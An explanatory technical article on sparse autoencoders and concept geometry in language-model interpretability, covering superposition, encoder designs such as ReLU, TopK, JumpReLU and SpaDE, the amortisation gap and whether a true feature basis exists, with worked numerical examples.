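# Sparse autoencoder dictionaries, concept geometry and the question of a true feature basis

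## Two descriptions of the same activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, called its activation. Later layers compute only from these activations, so the activations must contain whatever the model has computed about the text by that point. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, try to find out how the activations encode this information.

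Researchers describe the same neural network activations in two ways. In the dictionary view, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, each standing for a concept such as "is French text". A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network, can learn this list from data. In the geometric view, a concept is a shape, and the activations of inputs that share the concept fill a region or lie along a curve or surface. Much of either description can be translated into the other. Researchers disagree about whether any particular list of directions should count as the network's true feature basis.

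### More concepts than dimensions

Neurons, the individual coordinates of the activation vector, do not correspond one-to-one with concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts must share dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A single number h carries two independent yes-or-no concepts, each present with probability p. The network adds 1 to h when the first concept is present and subtracts 1 when the second is. The positive part of h then recovers the first concept, and the positive part of −h recovers the second. This readout fails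 only when both concepts are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, and the readout explains about 99% of the variance of each concept. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance, however rare the concepts are.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates how three concepts can fit into a plane, using three colours as the example. If the colours' directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, each has an inner product of −½ with the others. When only one colour is present, the readouts for the other two are negative, so setting negative values to zero recovers the input exactly. When all three are present equally, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one. Concepts can therefore be packed this way with little error as long as few are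 present at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks, where the features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. How much of this carries over to real networks is still an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons that respond to several concepts are weak evidence for it. If two concepts lay on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons would respond to both concepts without any superposition.

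### Activations as sparse sums

Superposition needs a rule for how concepts combine, and the usual one is addition. Under the linear representation hypothesis an activation x has the form

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, with only a few non-zero zᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ is how strongly the concept is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Its activation would be a sum of directions for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory, while the thousands of other concepts contribute nothing. With more concepts than dimensions, infinitely many choices of z produce the same x. But if z has few non-zero entries and the directions are sufficiently spread out, results from compressed sensing guarantee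 that x determines z.

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace this distinction to 2024 and point out that the strong version already has several counterexamples, including circles, spirals and onion-like shells. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute. It is enough to justify looking for a direction for a given concept, but only something close to the strong version would justify treating an SAE's learned list of directions as a full inventory of what the network represents.

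Writing a concept into an activation is also different from reading it out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy". For example, if "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), the two directions overlap. The probe (1, −0.75) can still read "cat" without interference from "happy", because its inner product is 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy". When there are more concepts than dimensions, no set of linear probes can isolate every concept this way, so the readout needs a nonlinear step.

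### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE supplies that step. Its encoder turns an activation into a code z, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is a latent. The SAE uses the latent's row of W to compute its strength from the activations, then adds the latent's column of D, called its atom, to the reconstruction in proportion to that strength. The atoms together form the dictionary. Papers often call latents "features", which assumes that they are units of the network, though this is still in question.

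Training adjusts W, D and the biases b and c to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty: the sum of the latent strengths, weighted by a constant λ. Counting the non-zero latents would be more direct, but small adjustments do not change the count, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. The sum can fall without the latents becoming sparser, because halving every strength and doubling the length of every atom leaves x̂ unchanged and halves the penalty. Designers prevent this by fixing the atoms at length one, or by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its atom. The sum also pushes strengths below their proper values even when a concept is plainly present, a bias known as shrinkage.

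SAE designs differ mainly in the function g, which is applied to v = Wx + b. ReLU keeps every positive entry of v and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the k largest entries and needs no sparsity penalty, because k fixes the sparsity. JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold θ, learned separately for each latent. Its training penalises the number of active latents and uses an artificial gradient where the true gradient is zero.

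For example, suppose x = (3, 2) and the atoms are a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder's rows equal the atoms, every entry of b is −1 and c is zero, then v = (2, 1, 2.4).

| Rule | Code z | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 1, 2.4) | (3.44, 2.92) | 1.04 |
| TopK with k = 1 | (0, 0, 2.4) | (1.44, 1.92) | 2.44 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 1.5 | (2, 0, 2.4) | (3.44, 1.92) | 0.20 |

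The weights are invented, so the errors can't be used to rank the designs, but the way each rule selects latents carries over to real SAEs. For a weaker activation, x = (1.5, 0.5), v is (0.5, −0.5, 0.3). ReLU keeps two latents, TopK still keeps one, and JumpReLU keeps none. The rule thus determines a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where it is active, and therefore the kinds of concept it can isolate.

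In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse code for natural images whose components resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. A year later they extended the method to codes with more components than dimensions. Classical methods solve a new optimisation problem for every input, and an autoencoder replaces that slow search with a single pass through an encoder. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) introduced keeping only the k largest entries. By 2021 researchers had applied dictionary learning to the layers of a language model, and in September 2023 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, did so with SAEs. A month later, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on a 512-neuron layer. They chose SAEs partly for scale and partly because they worried that stronger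 algorithms might extract features the model itself cannot access. In May 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, reached 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. However, about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

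### Why a dictionary is not a basis

A basis of a d-dimensional space is a set of d linearly independent vectors, and every vector in the space can be written as a combination of them in exactly one way. Principal component analysis finds such a basis, made up of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data varies along them. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) presents sparse dictionary learning as the generalisation from this fixed-size basis to an overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than dimensions.

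An overcomplete dictionary doesn't guarantee unique coefficients. The three atoms above lie in a plane, and x = (3, 2) equals both 3a₁ + 2a₂ and 1.5a₁ + 2.5a₃. Each code is exact and uses two atoms. The coefficients sum to 5 in the first and 4 in the second, so an SAE's sum penalty would be lower for the second, while a loss based on reconstruction alone would be the same for both. For some vectors, the sparsest code is unique. The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 2a₃, and any other combination of these atoms that produces it needs at least two of them. In higher dimensions, with few active concepts, a unique sparsest code can become typical, and uniqueness theorems state the conditions.

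Those examples take the atoms as given, but an SAE has to learn them too. When people speak of a true feature basis, they mean the atoms. They use the phrase loosely for a fixed list of directions from which the network builds its activations, which would be the same regardless of who trains the SAE or how large it is. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that "there is some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could grow without limit. They did not say whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in separately trained models pointed towards the former.

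*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises against reading an SAE as revealing a unique feature basis. The arbitrary order of the atoms is harmless, but co-occurrence is a more serious obstacle. If two concepts always appear together in the same proportion, one atom equal to their weighted sum reconstructs every activation as well as two separate atoms would, and uses one fewer latent. Reconstruction data alone therefore cannot separate the two concepts.

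### A direction, a region and a circle

To describe activations geometrically, researchers start with inputs that share a concept and examine where their activations lie. For some concepts, this gives much the same description as the dictionary, because distance along a single direction captures most of what there is to know about the concept. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its strength steers the model's text towards the bridge.

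Other concepts look more like regions of activation space. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into up to 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre and ten local directions of variation, so they can describe an activation by its region and its displacement from that region's centre. One broad region in Llama covers films, and its local directions separate the genres. A narrow one covers the single token "National", and its local directions correspond to the contexts in which the token occurs. Emotions take up several neighbouring regions. A local direction has meaning only relative to its region's centre, whereas an SAE atom is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere.

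*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, reports that activations for the days of the week form a circle, clustered at the corners of a heptagon in calendar order, so a day's position takes two coordinates read together. How to interpret the circle is contested. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, find that the model treats the days as seven separate states, with nothing meaningful on the arcs between them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional linear features. A circle in the activations is therefore compatible with an underlying dictionary of directions.

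### What a true list of features would have to be

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give a usable definition of a true feature basis in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no alternative is equally good), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into simpler ones). They mention a latent for "Einstein" that would not be atomic because it decomposes into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

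Their other example shows how sparsity can work against atomicity. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six atoms, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active latents for a blue square, while a dictionary with nine atoms, one per combination, needs only one. Each of the nine atoms is the sum of a colour atom and a shape atom, so both dictionaries can reproduce the same activations. If an SAE has room for nine atoms, the sparsity term in its loss therefore favours learning the combinations.

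The same example separates three claims that are easily confused. A dictionary reconstructs well if x̂ is close to x, as it is for both dictionaries here. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine its atoms, up to reordering and rescaling. When two dictionaries fit equally well, a further assumption is needed to exclude one of them. The model uses a dictionary's elements if computations in later layers depend on them. If those layers depend on colour but not shape, an atom for "square" could correctly describe the activation and still have no effect on the output. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the atom's contribution and observing what changes, so Shi and colleagues grade causal claims separately from claims to have recovered a direction. A successful intervention does not establish uniqueness either. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that steers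 a model towards or away from refusing requests, and note that other, still unidentified structures may also have a causal role in refusal.

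## How an encoder's shape limits the concepts it can isolate

An SAE's decoder can place its atoms anywhere, but an atom contributes to a reconstruction only in the region of activation space where the encoder activates its latent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that the shape of these regions builds an assumption about concepts into every SAE design. They treat the encoder's rule as a geometric operation, work out where it activates each latent, and ask how concepts would have to be arranged for one latent to isolate one concept.

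### Encoder rules as projections

The encoder applies its rule g to v = Wx + b. Projecting v onto a set S means replacing it with the nearest point of S:

Π(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖².

The constraint set S contains the codes that the design allows. For ReLU, these are all the codes without negative entries. Squared distance is a sum over entries, so we can find the nearest allowed value for each entry separately. Positive entries are already allowed, so they stay the same, and negative entries become zero, which is what ReLU does. For TopK, S contains the codes with no negative entries and at most k non-zero ones. Setting an entry vᵢ to zero adds vᵢ² to the squared distance, so the nearest allowed code keeps the k largest positive entries.

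JumpReLU needs an extra ingredient, the Heaviside step H, which returns 1 for a positive entry and 0 otherwise. To write H as a projection, add ½ to v and move to the nearer of 0 and 1, since v + ½ is closer to 1 exactly when v is positive. Over all latents, the constraint set is the set of corners of a hypercube. Hindupur and colleagues then write

JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θ·H(v − θ).

With θ = 1.5, an entry of 2.4 becomes 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4, and an entry of 1 becomes 0.

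This makes JumpReLU a sum of two projections, but it is not itself a projection, because it doesn't always send an input to the nearest possible output. With θ = 1.5, for example, it sends 1 to zero, although it can output values just above 1.5, which are closer. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) gives a simpler account, in which the encoder chooses the code π that minimises ½‖π − v‖² plus a penalty on π. Suppose π can't have negative entries and the penalty is λ for each non-zero entry. Keeping a positive vᵢ then adds λ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds vᵢ²/2, so the best code keeps the entries above √(2λ), which is JumpReLU with θ = √(2λ). Penalising the sum of the entries instead gives a shifted ReLU, and limiting the number of non-zero entries gives TopK.

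All three rules forbid negative strengths, which is also an assumption about concepts. If a network represents male and female as opposite ends of one axis, a non-negative code needs two latents to represent that axis. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so that one latent can cover both ends.

### Training on two levels

In classical sparse coding, each activation gets whichever code gives the lowest loss for the current dictionary. An SAE has less freedom. Leaving out the decoder's bias, Hindupur and colleagues write its training as one optimisation problem inside another:

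Outer problem: choose D, W and b to minimise the sum over x of ‖x − Dz(x)‖² + λR(z(x)).

Inner problem: z(x) = the π in S that minimises ‖Wx + b − π‖².

R is the sparsity penalty, which TopK does not use. The encoder returns the allowed code nearest to v. Because the inner problem does not contain D, this may not be the code that best reconstructs x. Training can adjust W to bring the two codes closer together, but every code must still have the form g(Wx + b). The best dictionary under this restriction can differ from the best dictionary for unrestricted codes. The encoder's form can therefore change which atoms an SAE learns, as well as when they are active.

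### Where each latent is active

A ReLU latent is active when wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, where wᵢ is its row of W. This condition defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU replaces the zero with θᵢ, which shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can be active on exactly the inputs with a given concept only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary separates its activations from all others.

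A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest latents, so the region where one latent is active depends on the others. Without biases, a group M of k latents is active where wₘ·x ≥ w_q·x for every m in M and every q outside it. With s latents, that makes k(s − k) inequalities, each with a flat boundary through the origin. Scaling x by any positive number preserves these inequalities, so the region extends outwards indefinitely. It is a hyperpyramid, a many-dimensional pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base. A latent's receptive field is the union of the hyperpyramids of all the groups that contain it.

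TopK selects latents based on the direction of the input x, regardless of its length, so a TopK latent can isolate a concept only if the concept differs from the others in angle. TopK also activates the same number of latents on every input. With k = 8, this is more latents than necessary for a concept whose activations vary along two directions, and too few for one whose activations vary along thirty. ReLU and JumpReLU can use different numbers of latents for different concepts.

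| SAE | Allowed codes | Receptive field | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative entries | Half-space | Linearly separable; dimension can vary |
| JumpReLU | Each entry zero or above its threshold | Half-space | Linearly separable; dimension can vary |
| TopK | No negative entries, at most k non-zero | Union of hyperpyramids | Separable by angle; same dimension for every concept |

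Hindupur and colleagues also reason in the opposite direction, from the concepts to the design of an SAE. The result is SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from learned points.

The TopK row needs a qualification about biases. Hindupur and colleagues derive it for an encoder without them, and add that many implementations subtract a shared bias from x, which moves every tip to the same new point. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, give each latent its own bias. They show that ranking latents by wᵢ·x + bᵢ, largest first, is the same as ranking them by

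‖x − wᵢ‖² − (2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖²),

smallest first. So TopK picks the latents whose rows are nearest to x, after an adjustment that depends on the bias. The resulting regions form a power diagram, a generalisation of the Voronoi diagram, which assigns every point to its nearest centre.

TopK can separate concepts by magnitude if each latent has its own bias. For example, three concepts might lie along one ray, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Without biases, the latents rank in the same order all along the ray, so TopK cannot separate the concepts. But if three latents have the scores t − 0.5, 2t − 2 and 3t − 4.5, where t is the distance along the ray, the first scores highest at t = 1, the second at t = 2 and the third at t = 3, so Top-1 isolates each concept. ReLU and JumpReLU cannot isolate the middle concept with any weights, because each latent is active on a half-space, and every half-space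 that contains the middle point also contains one of its neighbours.

Budd and colleagues also compare SAEs with the best possible autoencoder that applies a separate affine map (a linear map plus a constant) in each region. This autoencoder resembles clustering followed by a local principal component analysis, with more components in regions where the data vary in more directions. It reconstructs more accurately than an SAE, but an entry of its code means something different in every region. An SAE uses the same atoms across regions, which reduces accuracy but allows a latent to keep one meaning everywhere.

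### One point, two encoders

Suppose a dictionary has atoms e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), encoder rows equal to the atoms, and no biases. For x = (2, 1), the pre-activation v is also (2, 1). ReLU leaves v unchanged, so the reconstruction is exact. Top-1 allows only codes on the two positive half-axes. The closest points to v on these half-axes are (2, 0), at distance 1, and (0, 1), at distance 2, so Top-1 returns (2, 0), with a squared error of 1.

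Under ReLU, the first latent is active in the right half of the plane and the second in the upper half, so both are active in the upper-right quadrant, where x lies. Under Top-1, the diagonal divides that quadrant between them, and each latent is active alone in a 135-degree wedge.

Which encoder does better depends on what x stands for. If e₁ is "blue" and e₂ is "square", then x is a strongly blue square, and the Top-1 encoder drops "square". But suppose (2, 1) is a typical noun and (1, 2) a typical verb, and no word in the data is both. Both ReLU latents are active on both words, so neither isolates a part of speech. Each Top-1 latent is active on only one of the words, so the Top-1 encoder separates them, although it reconstructs both points less accurately.

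Training could fix the ReLU encoder in this case. A latent with row (1, −1) has a value of 1 on the noun and −1 on the verb before the ReLU, so it is active only on the noun. But no choice of weights gives the middle of the three concepts on a ray a ReLU latent of its own.

### What kind of duality this is

Hindupur and colleagues use "duality" to mean a correspondence between the regions in which latents are active and the regions that concepts occupy. This is looser than duality in convex optimisation, where a theorem pairs a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem and relates their optimal values. The paper's derivations of receptive fields are exact for the encoders it defines. It presents the step from receptive fields to assumptions about concepts as an informal theorem, and that step depends on defining a good latent as one that is active on one concept and nothing else.

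Without that standard, the conclusion is weaker. On the ray, a ReLU SAE could have one latent active beyond t = 1.5 and another active beyond t = 2.5. Neither latent isolates the middle concept, but the code as a whole still identifies it, because the first is active and the second inactive only between those values. The argument therefore shows a limit on what a single latent can isolate, but shows little about what the full code can distinguish. The limit is still serious in practice because researchers usually interpret latents one at a time.

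Every activation lies in some half-space, so a ReLU latent can always be active on a concept. The more common problem is that it is also active on other concepts. A companion post, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), therefore overstates the limit when it claims that if a concept lies outside an SAE's geometric bounds, "the latent unit will never activate for it".

Hindupur and colleagues also restrict their study to mutually exclusive concepts, where the presence of one implies the absence of the others. They expect the argument to hold for overlapping concepts, with different patterns of co-activation. Exclusivity suits parts of speech and object classes, but it fits poorly with the usual motivation for SAEs, which is that one input can contain several concepts at once. A headline about a tennis final, for example, contains a sport, a player and a place, and latents for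 those concepts need overlapping receptive fields. TopK allows some overlap whenever k is greater than 1, so the description of each concept as having its own separate hyperpyramid is strictly accurate only for Top-1.

### A direction that no half-space isolates

The linear representation hypothesis does not guarantee linear separability, and inputs with a concept need not lie further along its direction than inputs without it. For example, let the atoms be a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let at most two concepts be present at once, each at strength 1. The inputs without the third concept have activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square. The third concept alone gives (0.6, 0.8), which lies inside the square, so no line can separate the inputs with the third concept from those without it.

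Any half-space that contains a point inside a square also contains at least one of the square's corners. So a ReLU latent that is active when only the third concept is present must also be active on some input without that concept. Yet every activation here is an exact sum of decoder directions, and the seven possible activations are all different, so a nonlinear readout could recover the concepts without error.

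*Toy Models of Superposition* treated linear representations as "linearly accessible", meaning that a neuron in the next layer can select a concept in one step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates these two properties. If a probe pᵢ reads concept i from an activation x, its output is

pᵢ·x = zᵢ(pᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum over the other concepts j of zⱼ(pᵢ·aⱼ).

This sum is the interference, and it was zero for the "cat" probe because that probe is perpendicular to the direction for "happy". In an extreme construction, the readout still works even though all the atoms are nearly parallel and every probe is nearly perpendicular to its own atom. A latent's encoder row and its atom serve different purposes, so they can differ without either being wrong, though SAE users sometimes wonder which one is the concept's "true" direction.

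The number of dimensions affects how often interference makes an encoder fail. Suppose the network has m concepts, of which at most k are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover every combination from about k log(m/k) dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k². Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe, as in an SAE encoder, barely reduces this requirement.

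These guarantees cover the worst case, and most inputs are easier. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if the atoms are random and the set of active concepts is fixed in advance, a linear readout is accurate with high probability once there are on the order of k log m dimensions, where m is the number of concepts and k is the number active. For 100,000 concepts with 20 active, an allowed error of 0.5, a 1% chance of failure and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 2,700 dimensions, while the random construction behind the worst-case guarantee uses about 88,000. Language model activations have a few thousand dimensions, so a linear encoder could plausibly work on most inputs and fail on some.

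The atoms of a real network are not random, however. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions because they often occur together. The interference between them helps the readout when both are present, but makes an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" harder to read.

### The amortisation gap

Sparse inference is the task of finding the best sparse code for an activation, given a dictionary. An SAE amortises this task by replacing slow classical algorithms with a single pass through its encoder. The amortisation gap is the shortfall between the encoder's codes and the optimal ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

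Zhu and colleagues show that a standard encoder has the same form as the first round of one of the slower algorithms. That algorithm starts from an empty code. Each round measures the reconstruction error, adjusts the code to reduce it, and applies a rule g, such as ReLU. The first round has the form g(Wx + b), with W and b determined by the decoder. An SAE learns W and b separately, which improves that first guess, but it has no later rounds to correct mistakes.

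The three atoms above give an example of a code that a single round cannot compute. Suppose the best code is the one that reconstructs x exactly, using non-negative strengths with the smallest sum. For x = (3, 2), that code is 1.5a₁ + 2.5a₃, and for x = (1, 2), it is about 0.67a₂ + 1.67a₃. In general, the strength of a₃ should be 1.25 times the second coordinate when x lies between a₁ and a₃, and about 1.67 times the first coordinate when x lies between a₃ and a₂. A ReLU latent has only one row of weights, so it cannot compute both formulas.

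O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version. If N concepts share M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and inputs can contain two or more concepts, then no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU recovers every sparse code. This is true even when compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. The proof goes as follows:

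1. Take N inputs, each containing one concept, and tabulate the value of every latent before the ReLU. On its own concept's input, a latent should equal the concept's strength. On the other inputs, it should be zero or negative, so that the ReLU switches it off.
2. Now combine inputs i and j. The map is linear, so latent i's value on the combination is the sum of its values on the two inputs. That sum should still equal the strength of concept i, so latent i's value on input j must be exactly zero.
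3. Repeating this for every pair leaves a table with non-zero entries only on its diagonal, which has rank N. But the encoder sees the inputs only through M dimensions, so the rank can't exceed M. This is a contradiction.

The theorem is about recovering every possible code exactly, so it proves that a gap exists but not how large it is. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it is compatible with earlier proofs that one-layer encoders recover most random codes if their weights start near the true dictionary. The theorem also does not apply to encoders with several layers or rounds.

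O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and supplied the true dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was nearly 10% higher than the SAE's, and optimising each code individually did better still. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, with ten active, and found that the SAE's amortisation gap remained however much training data it had, while an iterative method's correlation with the truth rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by the time it had 1,000 samples.

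The results on a real language model are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The encoder with a hidden layer had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer active latents (31 against 36). Its latents were also easier to explain. When another language model predicted a latent's activity from a short description, the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, against about 0.6 for the SAE. Iterative sparse coding had about the same F1 score as the SAE but a higher reconstruction error (0.070), with about 19 effectively active entries. O'Neill's team suspects it was poorly tuned. These results favour a more expressive encoder, but they don't show that codes closer to the sparse optimum are better, especially as nobody knows the true codes for GPT-2.

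Closing the gap may also be undesirable, since Bricken and colleagues worry about extracting concepts that the model cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues, however, consider a simple encoder too restrictive because activations result from many rounds of nonlinear computation. Vompa adds that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can decode iteratively, and proposes an SAE that refines its code over several rounds. But transformers may not use this ability. If later layers read concepts linearly, a simple encoder may miss little that matters to the model, but if they decode iteratively, it could miss concepts that the model relies on.

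Even perfect sparse inference would not guarantee the right concepts, because sparsity would still favour a single atom for "blue square" over separate atoms for the colour and the shape.

### The parallel with disentanglement

Hindupur and colleagues compare their argument with an older result about disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the position and colour of an object in an image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be recoded in infinitely many ways so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, while their joint distribution stays the same.

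If two independent factors have standard normal distributions, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors that are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes the original two. Both pairs can generate the same data, so no method that uses only the data can determine which pair is the original. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random seeds and hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method, and the team could not identify the good models without labels.

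An SAE's encoder rule is the kind of assumption that Locatello's team says is necessary, and it helps only if the concepts fit it. The impossibility theorem doesn't carry over to SAEs, though, because it allows the data to depend on the factors in any way, whereas an SAE assumes a linear decoder and sparse codes. Sparsity rules out the rotation above because it would turn the code (2, 0) into roughly (1.41, 1.41). Codes that are often exactly zero also have no probability density, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

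After the impossibility result, disentanglement researchers turned to weak supervision, which uses extra information such as several views of the same object. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that SAE researchers do the same, for example by using the correlations between tokens in a sentence.

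## What happens when concepts break an SAE's assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) for concepts that break the assumptions of standard SAEs. They wanted it to isolate concepts that are not linearly separable, unlike ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and to adapt to concepts of different dimensions, unlike TopK SAEs. They compared it with these three designs on two synthetic datasets and two neural networks.

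### How SpaDE works

Each SpaDE latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance dᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖² from the activation to each prototype and turns it into a score, −λdᵢ, where λ is a learned scale. Near prototypes therefore score highest. The encoder then projects the scores onto the probability simplex, the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. This projection, sparsemax, has a simple form:

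zᵢ = max(−λdᵢ − τ, 0),

where τ is whatever number makes the entries sum to 1.

Suppose the squared distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 2, and λ is 1. The scores are −0.2, −0.5 and −2. If all three latents were active, τ would be (−2.7 − 1)/3, or about −1.23, and the third entry would be negative, but entries of a point on the simplex can't be negative. So only the first two are active, τ is (−0.7 − 1)/2 = −0.85, and the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0).

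The scale λ controls how sparse the code is. For the same distances, λ = 0.25 gives about (0.51, 0.43, 0.06) and λ = 4 gives (1, 0, 0). A latent can be active only if its squared distance is less than 1/λ above the smallest, so the number of active latents depends on how many prototypes are nearby. This lets SpaDE use more latents for a concept with more dimensions.

The difference between two squared distances is linear in x, because the ‖x‖² terms cancel. SpaDE's receptive fields therefore have flat faces, like those of the other designs, but surrounding prototypes can close a field off on every side, whereas a ReLU latent's half-space always extends to infinity. Training also adds a penalty, the sum of zᵢdᵢ, which pulls active prototypes towards the data.

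SpaDE combines sparsemax with selection by distance, and each also works separately. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) applies sparsemax to similarity scores between an input and a list of concept vectors, so the number of active latents varies. Budd and colleagues showed that a TopK encoder with a separate bias for each latent already selects latents by an adjusted distance. The TopK encoder in Hindupur's comparison has only a shared bias, so the experiments below provide little evidence about TopK encoders with separate biases.

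### Six clusters in a plane

To test separability, Hindupur's team generated six clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. Adjacent centres were 60 degrees apart as seen from the origin, and their distances from it alternated between 1 and 3. Each cluster had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in every direction. Each SAE had 128 latents, far more than the number of clusters.

The three distant centres form a triangle around the origin, and the midpoint of each side is 1.5 from the origin. Each near centre lies in the direction of one of these midpoints but only 1 from the origin, so it is inside the triangle. Any half-plane that contains a near centre therefore also contains a distant one, so no ReLU or JumpReLU latent can be active at a near centre alone.

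This limits the latent's F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. For any half-plane, at least one distant centre lies as deep inside it as the near centre does. The clusters have the same size and spread, so the half-plane includes at least as many points from that distant cluster as from the near one. Precision therefore can't exceed one half, and even with perfect recall F1 can't exceed two-thirds. A half-plane can almost reach this limit. If the near cluster is at 60 degrees, a half-plane facing 30 degrees, with its boundary 0.43 from the origin, includes nearly all of that cluster and of the distant cluster at 0 degrees, and almost nothing else. Its F1 is about 0.665.

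The encoder's shape limits the score on a near cluster to two-thirds, but the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did worse. Their scores, averaged over each SAE's five best latents, stayed below 0.5 at every sparsity level, although both designs scored 1 on a distant cluster. A half-plane that points directly at the near cluster would also include both neighbouring distant clusters, giving a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. The trained latents may have pointed this way, though averaging over five latents could also explain the gap.

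SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters. With a prototype at every centre and λ = 1, each centre activates only its own latent, because the two closest centres are a squared distance of 3 apart. But SpaDE also split one cluster into two groups of codes, although its points came from a single round distribution. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's latents can over-specialise in this way when its codes are too sparse.

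TopK scored only moderately on both clusters, which is harder to explain. The clusters are separable by angle, as TopK assumes, and a Top-1 encoder with one latent per cluster would classify more than 99% of the points correctly. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the latents vary in ways the average doesn't show, since the best single latent captured the distant cluster well.

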